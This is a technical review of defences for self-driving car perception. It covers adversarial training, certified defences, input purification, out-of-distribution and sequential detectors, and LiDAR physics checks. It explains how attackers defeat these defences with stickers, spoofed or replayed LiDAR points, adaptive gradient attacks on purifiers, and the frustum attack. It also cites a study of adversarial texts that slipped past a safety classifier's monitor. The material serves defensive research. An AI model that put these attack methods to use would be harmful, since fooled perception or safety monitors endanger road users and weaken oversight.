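| ImageNet, 4/255 | Smaller network (2026) | 76.3 | 56.4 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Billion-parameter network (2024) | 83.9 | 71.0 |

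Images that the network gets wrong even without an attack also lower its robust accuracy, so this measure slightly exaggerates the attacker's power. The billion-parameter network fails on 29% of attacked images, but it would have mislabelled 16% anyway. The attack causes the network to mislabel about 15% of the images it would otherwise get right.

Robust training also makes networks less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same design and found that the robust ones were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the gap was 14 points where he could match the design exactly. Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust features would lead us to expect this loss. A car using a robust model would have lower accuracy on every drive, even though attacks are very rare.

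### Changes that the training left out

The designer has to choose the set *S* in advance, and the network mainly learns to resist changes in that set. A limit of 8/255 lets each pixel change by at most about 3% of the brightness range, but a sticker can turn a pixel from black to white, which is about 32 times as much.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) concluded that training with a per-pixel limit did not make networks robust to other kinds of attack and could make them seem safer than they were. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training still generalises poorly to unseen attacks, such as slight warping of the image. Training the network further on the new attack then weakened its resistance to the old one. Penalising large shifts in the network's raw scores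 under attack reduced this forgetting but did not eliminate it.

The billion-parameter network was trained only against attacks with a per-pixel limit, but it also partly resisted other kinds. Wang, Li and colleagues measured 70.4% robust accuracy when the limit was instead on the overall distance between the original and altered images. Accuracy fell to 46.7% when the limit was on the sum of all changes, which lets an attacker alter a few pixels strongly. That limit was equivalent to turning 25 pixels from black to white, while a sticker on 2% of the same image would cover about 1,000 pixels.

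### Proofs for small changes

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the label the classifier gives a particular image. Within that limit, the proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, which experiments cannot test.

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019, works with any classifier. The software makes many copies of the image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. Let *p* be the probability of that label. If an attacker moves the image by a distance *d*, the noisy copies of the old and new images still overlap, so the probability can't fall below

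Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The label is safe while this value stays above one half, which is true for every *d* smaller than

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and *R* is about 0.64. An attacker who moves the image by 0.3 can reduce the probability of the correct label from 90% to no lower than 75%, so it remains the most likely label.

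The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which are on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.64, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, changes each value by 0.64/√150,528 = 0.0017, less than half of one brightness step. The attacks in the ImageNet benchmark can cover a distance of 6.1, nearly ten times as far. If the attacker confines the 0.64 to a sticker covering 2% of the image, each value there can change by about three steps. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a distance of √3, or 1.7, which is outside the guarantee.

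More noise would increase *R* if *p* stayed the same, but σ = 0.5 is already half of the full brightness range, and adding more would obscure the image and lower *p*. The software also has to estimate *p* by sampling. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, it can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that *p* is at least 0.993, which limits *R* to 1.23. At ten frames a second, testing 1,000 copies of each frame takes 10,000 classifier runs a second for one camera. Huang and colleagues note that certified defences often either slow the system down considerably or resist actual attacks less well than adversarial training.

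### Proofs against stickers

PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022, gives a more useful guarantee for roads. It assumes that the attacker can change anything inside one small square of the image but nothing outside it. A mask that covers the square stops it from influencing the classifier. Because the square's location is unknown, PatchCleanser tries masks all over the image.

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied it to German traffic signs in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. The images were 128 pixels wide and the patch was 20 pixels wide, covering about 2.4% of the image's area. They used a grid of 36 overlapping masks, each 38 pixels wide, so that at least one mask covers the patch wherever it is.

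The software first runs the classifier once with each mask. If all 36 labels agree, it returns that label. If some masks give a different label from the majority, it keeps each of those masks in place and reruns the classifier with a second mask in every position. If a minority label stays the same with every second mask, the software returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

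The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including each mask on its own, which makes 36 × 37/2 = 666 tests. Suppose an image passes and an attacker then adds a patch. The mask that covers the patch gives the correct label, and so does that mask combined with any other. If the correct label is in the minority in the first round, every mask in the second round gives that same label, so the defence outputs it. The defence rejects a wrong minority label because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label.

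*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the pixels, with 83.9% accuracy on ordinary images. On traffic signs, Saxena and colleagues could at first certify only 1.7% of images with one ordinary network and 4.8% with another. A mask in the centre hides the digits on a speed-limit sign, so a 30 sign looks like an 80 sign. With the weaker network, PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit images.

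They then trained the networks on images with pairs of masks, concentrating on the centre. The share of certified images rose to 53.5% and 60.0%. The better network labelled 93.7% of unattacked signs correctly with the defence running, compared with 99.2% for an ordinary network without it. Certification therefore added about five errors per hundred signs and required up to 666 runs of the classifier per image.

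The remaining 40% of signs may be safe, but nobody has proved it. The guarantee also doesn't apply if the attacker uses two stickers or a larger one. And because the proof starts from a clean image with a known label, it works on a test set but can't be used in a moving car to check whether the sign ahead is one of the safe ones. *MRCert* (2026) is an attempt to certify images after deployment, when they may already contain a patch.

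### Cleaning the input

Input purification tries to remove the attacker's changes from an image before classification and leaves the classifier itself unchanged. Simple purifiers blur or compress the image. A diffusion purifier adds enough noise to mask the attacker's pattern, then uses a diffusion model to turn the result back into a plausible photograph. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that purifiers mostly smooth the harmful change until it has less effect, and rarely restore the original image.

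Patch removal looks for a region with unusually high influence on the output, or unusually dense detail, and blanks it out or paints over it. GuardAI, an EU-funded project, is developing a version that needs no training, along with purifiers for camera images and LiDAR data (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026, *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques*). Without a certificate, patch removal works only while stickers look unusual, and an attacker who knows the test can design one that passes it.

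Published scores for purifiers, even competitive ones, depend on how strong the test attacks were. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025), for example, reports robust accuracy roughly equal to that of the best methods that use no extra training data.

### How diffusion purifiers lost their high scores

To attack a classifier protected by a purifier, an attacker needs the gradient from the original pixels through the purifier to the label. A diffusion purifier may run for several hundred steps, and keeping them all in memory to compute that gradient is impractical. The purifier also adds fresh noise on every run, so a change to the image that works in one run may fail in the next.

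To attack a purifier, researchers ran it normally but calculated the gradient as if its output were the same as its input. This shortcut works well against blurring and compression, which change an image only a little. A diffusion purifier changes even a clean image considerably, so the shortcut sent the attack in poor directions. Many attacks therefore failed even though the classifier behind the purifier was still easy to fool. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) explains that AutoAttack results also overstated the strength of these defences because the purifier obscured the gradients that AutoAttack relies on.

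Later attackers dealt with each obstacle. They saved some of the purifier's intermediate results and recalculated the others when needed, which took more computing time but gave them exact gradients. They also averaged the gradient over many random runs, the same idea that made the 3D-printed turtle work from many angles. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that new evaluations then showed the original ones had overestimated the benefit. One of the new evaluations measured robust accuracy at 45.83%.

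These tests are slow, which is one reason weak tests persist. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports an attack on a weakened purifier that used only nine diffusion steps, starting from 64 images the purifier handled correctly. After two days on two data-centre processors, the attack had reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1%, or 9 images. *NADD* (2026) reports robust accuracy on only 512 images because of the computation required. With a sample of that size, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

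Other defences have had the same problem as diffusion purifiers. When researchers ran AutoAttack on a large number of published defences, almost all were less robust than the original papers had reported. According to Huang and colleagues, RobustBench excludes defences that rely on randomness at run time, because adaptive attacks frequently break them. A defence can stop every existing attack by making the gradient hard to calculate, without improving the classifier.

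A fair test therefore needs an adaptive attack, one designed to beat the defence. Even then, the measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit, since a better attack may exist. Saxena and colleagues report 85.7% accuracy on traffic signs with actual patches, but they designed those patches against the network without its defence. An adaptive attack could lower that figure, but not their 60% certified accuracy, as long as the attacker keeps to a single patch of the stated size.

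### More data and larger models

The strongest argument for continuing to repair the classifier is that robustness improves with scale. Wang, Li and colleagues used a model about five times larger than earlier ones, trained it on about a thousand times more data, and raised the best robust accuracy on ImageNet by 11.4 points. They limited the computation by training mostly on small images with weak attacks, then finishing with a short period of full-sized images and stronger attacks. At this scale, a robust classifier can also match ordinary models on unattacked images. The network's accuracy on these was 83.9%, slightly above the median of 82.6% for the ordinary models in Bunzel's comparison.

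Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far this can go by training networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitting curves to the results. Their best network reached 74% on CIFAR-10, three points above the previous record. The curves rise slowly and level off at about 90%. Reaching that level with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

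Some of the attacks changed the image enough to make its original label wrong, which explains part of the missing 10%. In a small study, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked images for this reason.

A more efficient training algorithm could greatly reduce the 10³⁰ figure, so it is a reason to look for better methods rather than a permanent barrier. But progress on these benchmarks has been slow since 2024, and some of the evidence on scale is unfavourable. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 40 pretrained networks on tasks with little training data and found that robust pretraining helped less in larger designs, although its largest networks had only about 90 million parameters. For now, designers can make a classifier much more robust, but not safe to leave unchecked. The benchmarks also use still photographs and tiny changes, so they give little indication of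 how often a painted car or a roadside poster would fool a classifier.

### When the measurement is false

All these methods concern the step from measurement to label. A certificate guarantees that the classifier gives the same label to a measurement *m* and to every other measurement within some distance of it. It does not show whether *m* matches the road.

If a laser attack supplies all the points that a real car would return, the classifier receives the same input in both cases and has to give the same output, so training cannot make it right both times. A robustness certificate would only prove that the classifier still labels the false car as a car when the points move slightly.

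A more robust classifier helps when spoofing also depends on a classification error, as in the early attack on Apollo. A designer could try to prove that a limited number of false points can never make it detect a vehicle. But the system can't tell a complete false car from a real one without information from outside the current scan, such as data from another sensor or an earlier scan.

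## Telling an attack from an unfamiliar input

Besides making the classifier harder to fool, designers can try to detect unusual inputs and switch to simpler rules when they find one. Such a detector measures how much an input differs from the classifier's training data, so it can flag many unfamiliar but harmless inputs and miss some attacks that look entirely familiar.

### Shift, unfamiliarity and attack

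Distribution shift means that the inputs in use differ statistically from the training data. It is a property of many inputs together. An out-of-distribution input is a single input that the training distribution would almost never produce. What makes something an attack is intent, not how the input looks. None of these implies another:

| Case | Distribution shift | Out-of-distribution input | Attack |
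|---|---|---|---|
| Fog at dawn, after training in clear weather | Yes | Yes | No |
| A city with far more cyclists than the training data | Yes | No | No |
| One lorry carrying a wind-turbine blade | No | Yes | No |
| One replayed LiDAR trace of an ordinary car | No | No | Yes |

In a replay attack, the attacker records the points a LiDAR receives from a parked car and later sends the same pattern to a passing vehicle as laser pulses. If the copy is good, normal traffic could have produced the resulting scan.

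Fog and glare can be dangerous without any attacker. The Chinese technology site 快科技, in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), reported that the US road-safety regulator was investigating nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system was on and glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded the car's cameras' performance.

In a covariate shift, such as fog, the images change but the classifier's labels still apply. In a semantic shift, objects appear that fit none of those labels. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that designers often want the classifier to keep working under a mild covariate shift rather than raise an alarm.

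Unfamiliar inputs are also not the same as inputs the classifier gets wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should reject wrong predictions, whether or not the input is unfamiliar. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) takes the same approach and points out that even the training data often contain inputs the classifier gets wrong. Rejecting wrong predictions is a better goal when failures are accidental, but it does not solve the replay problem, because the classifier's answer, "car", is correct for the measurement and wrong only about what is on the road.

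### "Detect the anomaly, then switch to rules"

Regulators have an interest in such monitors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies them to aircraft that land by camera, names the EU's aviation safety agency among the authorities that stress the need for them. As a defence against attacks, the idea rests on four premises:

1. An attack makes the input look unusual to the detector, even if the attacker knows how the detector works.
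2. The detector raises an alarm while there is still time to act.
3. Harmless inputs seldom raise an alarm.
4. After an alarm, the rules make safer decisions than the classifier would.

Switching to rule-based fallback when an input looks abnormal protects a car only if four conditions hold. The attack must look abnormal, or it will get through. The alarm must come early enough to prevent a crash. False alarms must be rare, or the car will keep stopping for no reason. Finally, the fallback rules must not rely on the same spoofed data as the classifier.

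The argument is more plausible for some attacks than for others. Flooding a LiDAR produces scattered points that look nothing like a street, so a detector has a good chance of recognising the attack. A replayed car is designed to look like ordinary input, which contradicts the argument's first premise.

### Scoring one input at a time

The simplest detectors use the classifier's own confidence:

*s*(*x*) = maxₖ *p*(*k* | *x*)

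Here *p*(*k* | *x*) is the probability the network gives to class *k*. The software raises an alarm if the highest of these probabilities is below a threshold.

Li, Lu and colleagues tested this and similar scores on 14 networks trained on ImageNet. At thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. A network trained only on cats and dogs can give only those two labels, and it may confidently label an aeroplane "cat" if the aeroplane has a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. Ordinary images can also produce low confidence, for example when they contain several objects. Getting past the detector is even easier for an attacker, who can use the same gradient to change the label and raise the confidence.

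Other detectors measure distance in feature space. The software runs the training images through the network and records the list of numbers, *z*, that the network calculates just before it chooses a label. It averages these features for each class to get a centre *μ*_c, and calculates a matrix Σ that describes how the features normally vary around the centres. The score for a new input is its distance from the nearest centre:

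*D*(*x*) = min over *c* of (*z* − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*_c)

The factor Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to deviations in directions where ordinary images vary a lot. Feature distance fails if the network never learned the features that distinguish the new object. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used feature distance to detect dogs. A randomly chosen dog image looked more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen ordinary image only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

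A further option is to train several networks separately and measure how much they disagree:

*I*(*x*) = *H*(average of the *p*ₘ) − average of the *H*(*p*ₘ)

Here *p*ₘ is the set of class probabilities from network *m*, and *H* is entropy, which is zero for a certain answer and largest when all classes are equally likely. If one network is 99% sure of "vehicle" and another is 99% sure of "road", *I* is about 0.64. If both give each label 50%, *I* is zero because their predictions are the same. But networks trained on more ordinary data agree with each other more, including about objects that none of them has seen.

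*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) reported that research on LiDAR was limited and had no dedicated benchmark. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used a newer benchmark, STU, whose drives include real road hazards and deliberately placed objects such as buckets, chairs and surfboards. A standard network labelled an armchair on the road as "road".

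In the table, each detector's threshold is low enough to flag 95% of the points on unfamiliar objects. The last column is a separate score for finding whole objects.

| Detector | Ordinary points flagged (%) | Recall of whole objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest class score | 81.5 | 26.1 |
| Several networks combined | 58.1 | 16.8 |
| Neural Distribution Prior | 3.3 | 25.6 |

The new method is much better on individual points, but it still wrongly flags 3.3% of ordinary points, or 3,300 in a scan that contains 100,000 of them. The software then has to group flagged points into objects. When counted as objects, the new method found no more of the hazards than the simplest method did, but it reported far fewer false ones.

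Part of the gain came from training on artificial hazards. Li, Xiang and colleagues made these by raising patches of road surface in recorded scans, creating shapes somewhat like a bucket or a chair on the road. Such training may help less with other unexpected inputs. In one experiment by Li, Lu and colleagues, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but did not do so for hamsters and mice.

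A detector that scores LiDAR points can also miss a removal attack, because the attack may leave no points on a pedestrian for the detector to score.

### Watching a stream of inputs

A sequential test looks for a change in a whole stream of inputs. One common version keeps the most recent scores in a sliding window and compares them with a fixed set of reference scores from normal operation:

*D* = max over *s* of |*F*_window(*s*) − *F*_reference(*s*)|

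The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, *D*, is the largest difference between *F*(*s*) for the reference scores and *F*(*s*) for the recent ones, where *F*(*s*) is the share of scores no greater than *s*. If 10% of the reference scores are at most 0.6 but 45% of the recent ones are, *D* is at least 0.35.

Another version works like a gambler who bets that something has changed. The software first ranks each new score against the reference scores. If only 4 of 500 reference scores are at least as extreme, the new score gets a p-value of (4 + 1)/(500 + 1), or about 0.01. The gambler's wealth *W* starts at 1 and changes with each input:

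*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ × *κ* *p*ₜ^(*κ*−1)

With *κ* = 0.3, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 7.5, while a p-value of 0.5 roughly halves it. If nothing has changed, the game is fair, and the probability that *W* ever reaches 1/α is at most α. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) therefore uses 1/α as the alarm threshold. The guarantee requires p-values that behave like independent random draws between 0 and 1, and p-values from successive video frames generally do not.

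A long quiet period also slows the test down. After 100 ordinary inputs, the wealth has typically shrunk so much that returning to 1 takes about 25 inputs with a p-value of 0.01. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains that if the software ranks new scores against everything it has seen, inputs from after the change enter the comparison and start to look typical, which a fixed reference set avoids.

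Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, measured how long such tests take to detect a change. The study used classifiers that screen text for harmful requests, not vehicle sensors. Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, mostly harmful. The KS test eventually raised an alarm in all 800 runs, which covered four classifiers and five kinds of change. In 86.8% of runs, it raised an alarm only after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change.

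With a window of 100 prompts, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. If a car's detector needed as many frames, the alarm would take about four seconds at ten frames a second. A car moving at 20 metres per second would travel 79 metres in that time, almost the whole distance to the broken-down van in the earlier example. The average delay ranged from 24 prompts for the easiest combination of classifier and change to 94 for the hardest.

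Leong dealt with the quiet-period problem by starting a new gambler at every input and keeping the latest 50. Using 50 gamblers requires a higher threshold of 50/0.05 = 1,000, which four p-values of 0.01 in a row are enough to reach. Because 500 reference scores limit how small a p-value can be, an alarm takes at least three inputs, however strange they are. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) therefore recommends this kind of test for detecting lasting changes, but not as a replacement for screening single inputs.

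Rare attacks within normal traffic take even longer to detect. In a simulation by Leong, the KS test detected at least 80% of changes only when at least 20% of inputs came from the new source. CUSUM, a test that adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate with only 4% of inputs from the new source, but took about 930 inputs, or a minute and a half of video at ten frames a second.

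Some evidence comes from vehicles, all of it simulated. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) reports detection with very few false alarms and short delays for an emergency braking system and a self-driving controller. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) runs two betting tests side by side on flight simulator data to tell a degraded sensor from a new environment, and it identified the right cause in every scenario without false alarms. This comes closest to diagnosing why an input looks strange, but neither cause was an attack designed to look like the other.

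### Attackers who know the detector

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs. Many failed even when the attacker knew nothing about them, and the properties they used to distinguish adversarial inputs from natural ones were not inherent to adversarial inputs.

Leong found a similar weakness in a monitor that used only the attacked classifier's scores. It missed a set of 22 successful adversarial texts in 38 of 40 runs, since most of them scored much like harmless text. With so few texts, any change would have been hard to detect.

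Comparing two classifiers worked better. A second classifier that the attacker had not targeted flagged 37 of 49 adversarial texts that the first one accepted, and the best second classifier flagged 46. But in a separate test, an attacker with full access to two versions of one classifier fooled both on 6 of the 13 texts that both had originally flagged.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier. If the detector labels a clean image *x* correctly and, for every image within a distance ε of *x*, either gives the correct label or rejects the image, then the resulting classifier correctly labels every image within ε/2 of *x*.

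The attacker submits an altered image *x̂*, at most ε/2 from *x*. If the detector accepts it, its label is correct. If the detector rejects it, the new classifier searches all images within ε/2 of *x̂* for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. The search always succeeds because *x* itself is within range. Any accepted image *x′* must also have the correct label, because

*d*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *x̂*) + *d*(*x̂*, *x′*) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

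The search would take far too long in practice, so the proof does not produce a usable classifier, but it can be used to check published claims. A detector that handled 90% of CIFAR-10 images at a limit of 16/255 would imply a classifier that handled 90% at 8/255, where the leaderboard's best network handles 75.3%. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time, most likely because the detectors' designers had tested them against weak attacks.

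The proof assumes that *d* is a true distance, meaning that the path between two images is never shorter via a third image than directly. The size of a sticker does not meet this condition, so the theorem does not cover stickers. The theorem allows for good detectors. It shows that a detector can cover about twice the change that a classifier can, so anyone who claims much more is also claiming a breakthrough in classification.

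### What ordinary data cannot teach

A replay runs into a more basic limit. Let *P* be the distribution of ordinary inputs and *Q* that of the attacker's inputs. For any test, however clever,

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any set of inputs

If the attacker replays traces of real cars perfectly, *P* and *Q* are the same for scans of cars, so the right-hand side is zero. A detector that catches 90% of the replays then also rejects 90% of real cars. Only information from outside the scan could help, as with a more robust classifier.

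Even if ordinary and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, a detector still has to learn the boundary between them from ordinary examples alone. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when this is possible. They call detection learnable if some training method gets arbitrarily close to the best detector of a given type as the number of ordinary examples grows, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are.

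Detection is provably not learnable if every pair of distributions is allowed, except for trivial detectors. It can remain unlearnable even when the two distributions don't overlap. This second result assumes that the type of detector can accept infinitely many inputs, that it could flag any given input, and that it has limited complexity, in a technical sense that covers most neural networks. For standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images formally meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that this is little help in practice.

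Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reached more hopeful conclusions by adding assumptions and letting the number of examples needed depend on the situation. If every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every ordinary one, the detector can accept any input within τ of a training example and reject everything else. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer ordinary ones as the training set grows. If the ordinary inputs also lie within a region of known size, the designer can say in advance how many examples are enough.

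That number can be enormous. Dividing a ten-dimensional cube into cells a tenth as wide gives ten billion cells, and each would need its own example. These theorems therefore do not rule out detecting a lorry with a turbine blade, which may well be far from ordinary traffic, but they offer little help against an attacker, who has every reason to stay within τ. A small pixel change moves an image only slightly, and a replayed trace can be at zero distance from normal data.

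### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a detector raises a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary frames. At ten frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so the detector would raise an average of 3.6 false alarms an hour.

Attacks are much rarer. If a car were attacked once every 10,000 hours and the detector caught every attack, there would still be 36,000 false alarms for each real one, so an alarm would have a 0.003% chance of indicating an attack. To have no more false alarms than attacks, the detector could raise at most one false alarm in 360 million frames. Ranking a single frame against 500 reference scores cannot set a threshold that strict.

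Leong's KS test raised false alarms in 2% to 9.5% of streams of 500 harmless prompts. At ten frames a second, 500 frames take 50 seconds, so the same rates would give a car roughly 1.4 to 6.8 false alarms an hour.

One remedy is to require several alarms in a row. If frames were independent, the chance of a false alarm in *k* particular frames in a row would fall from 1/10,000 to (1/10,000)ᵏ. But the delay grows too. If the detector flags each attacked frame with probability *q*, the average number of frames until *k* alarms in a row is

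(1 − *q*ᵏ) / ((1 − *q*) *q*ᵏ)

The table uses *q* = 0.5 and a speed of 20 metres per second. The middle columns give the average time between false alarms, first with independent frames and then with a 90% chance that a false alarm continues into the next frame. In both cases, 1 in 10,000 ordinary frames triggers the detector.

| Alarms required in a row | Hours between false alarms, independent frames | Hours between false alarms, persistent alarms | Distance travelled before detecting an attack |
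|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 4 m |
| 2 | 2,800 | 3.1 | 12 m |
| 3 | 28 million | 3.4 | 28 m |
| 5 | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 4.2 | 124 m |

If frames were independent, requiring three alarms in a row would nearly eliminate the problem, but the car would travel 28 metres while waiting for them. The car in the earlier example could wait that long, since it has 55 metres in which to find the van and start braking. Waiting for five alarms in a row would usually make it brake too late. A better detector shortens the delay considerably. With *q* = 0.9, three alarms in a row take 3.7 frames on average, or about 7 metres.

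Unfamiliar objects are more likely to trigger alarms persistently than briefly. A lorry carrying a turbine blade looks strange in frame after frame, so requiring three alarms in a row filters out brief flickers but not the lorry. An attacker who knows the rule can also pause the attack in every third frame to avoid meeting it, and the car's tracker may carry the attack's effect across the gaps.

*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) explains that designers of sequential tests control the same trade-off through the average run length, the expected number of inputs before a false alarm. A run length measured on one kind of input may not apply to another. When Leong replaced uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code and creative writing, the KS test's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on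 representative prompts brought it down to 2.6%. *WATCH* (2025) describes a betting test that adapts to some changes in the inputs as it runs. For a car, the equivalent of recalibrating would be to include fog, snow and unusual lorries in the reference data. That would reduce false alarms, but it would also make the test less likely to detect an attack that looks like fog.

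## Rules that test detections against physics

A plausibility rule tests whether a detection is physically possible. Engineers decide in advance what cannot be true, and the software rejects or flags any detection that would require it. A statistical detector may flag a lorry carrying a wind-turbine blade because its training data contained nothing similar. A plausibility rule would not reject the lorry, which is solid, stands on the road and moves at a normal speed, but it can reject an ordinary-looking car if laser beams passed straight through it.

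Most plausibility rules still contain numbers that engineers take from data, such as how much noise to tolerate. They differ from learned detectors because an engineer chooses what each rule measures and can explain each rejection in terms of that measurement.

### Laser beams that pass through a car

In 2020, LiDAR attackers could add at most about 200 false points, while a real car just ahead returns about 2,000. Detectors still classified these false points as cars, because real cars also return few points when they are distant or partly hidden. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* tested this explanation by taking the points of 100 partly hidden cars from the KITTI driving dataset and moving them to an open spot five to eight metres ahead. Three detectors still reported all of them as cars, nearly always with almost the same confidence as before. The result was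 the same when the points came from cars more than 30 metres away.

A nearby, unobstructed car cannot return so few points. CARLO, a filter based on this fact, combines two tests.

One test measures free space inside the detected box. A laser beam travels in a straight line, so everything between the LiDAR and the point where the beam stops must be empty. The software divides the box into cubes with 25-centimetre sides, marks every cube that a beam crossed as free, and calculates

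*f* = free cubes / all cubes in the box

A real car stops the beams at its surface, so they don't reach most of the box and *f* is low. With a false car, most beams pass through the gaps between the false points and hit the road or a building beyond. A box 4 metres long, 2 metres wide and 1.5 metres high contains 768 cubes. If beams crossed 600 of them, *f* would be 0.78, so most of the supposed car would be empty space.

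The free-space test takes about 100 milliseconds per vehicle, as long as a whole LiDAR frame, so CARLO runs a quicker test before it. This one uses the cone of view that runs from the LiDAR through the outline of the box and out the other side:

*g* = points behind the box / all points in the cone

Suppose the cone contains 2,000 points, of which 200 are false points inside the box and 1,800 lie behind it. Then *g* is 0.9, so 90% of the beams went through the supposed car, whereas only a small share get past a real one. The quick test takes about 5 milliseconds, but points on the ground make the result less reliable if the detector's box is slightly out of place. CARLO therefore uses it for the obvious cases and applies the free-space test to the rest, which brings the average down to 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle.

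On KITTI scans with simulated false cars, CARLO reduced the mean attack success rate per scan from about 80% to 5.5%. The remaining successes came from badly fitting bounding boxes. About 0.5% of the detections CARLO rejected were real vehicles, all at least 40 metres away. That share would be higher in normal traffic, which has hardly any fakes to reject, so CARLO's effect on ordinary accuracy is more informative. With CARLO running, the PointPillars detector scored 78.6 on moderately difficult cars, compared with 76.9 for the original detector without an attack. The score rose because CARLO also removed ordinary mistakes, such as a flower bed labelled as a vehicle.

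The researchers also tried to train a detector to use the same physics. In sequential view fusion (SVF), a network processes the scan as seen from the LiDAR's position, where the gaps between false points are easier to see, and estimates how likely each point is to belong to a vehicle. The detector then receives both the points and these estimates. SVF reduced the mean attack success rate to about 2.3%, less than half of CARLO's figure. However, it requires retraining the detector and slightly reduces accuracy, from 76.9 to 74.1 for PointPillars.

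### A false car behind a real one

CARLO has to accept cars with few lidar points when they stand behind other objects. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) exploit this with the frustum attack, described in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*. A frustum is a pyramid with its tip cut off, here the region of space within a car's outline in the camera image.

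A single camera measures direction but not distance, so the outline of a car in the image fits an object anywhere along that line of sight. The attacker adds false LiDAR points in the same direction as a real car but at a different distance. Fusion software that matches LiDAR points to the car in the image may then use the false ones. In one example, a real car 25 metres ahead returned 238 points. A random cluster of 20 false points seven metres behind it made a fusion system report the car at the false position instead of the true one.

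CARLO does not reject this false car, because the real car in front blocks nearly all the beams that would pass through its box. If the 20 false points replace 20 of the real car's points, the cone contains 218 points in front of the false box, 20 inside it and none behind, so *g* is zero. The free-space test finds few free cubes for the same reason. Both results are what an ordinary car hidden behind another would produce. A camera check finds no contradiction either, because the image shows a car in that direction.

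Spoofing that ignored the camera image generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four fusion systems tested. With the frustum attack, at least one arrangement of false points worked for nearly every target car between 15 and 40 metres away. That result takes the best of many simulated arrangements for each car, and an attacker at the roadside could not try them in turn.

Hallyburton and colleagues then ran the defences on attacks with false points 5 to 16 metres behind the target. Depending on the detector, 92% to 100% of successful attacks still succeeded with CARLO, and 90% did with SVF. They did not measure these rates for false points in front of the real car. CARLO should do better in that case, because beams would pass through the false box and hit the real car behind it.

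### Shadows on the road

An object that blocks laser beams leaves an empty region behind it, where the LiDAR measures nothing. Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, used these shadows to check detections, including pedestrians and cyclists, for which CARLO works poorly. If the LiDAR is at height *H* and an object of height *h* ends at distance *d*, the shadow on flat ground has length

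*l* = *d* × *h* / (*H* − *h*)

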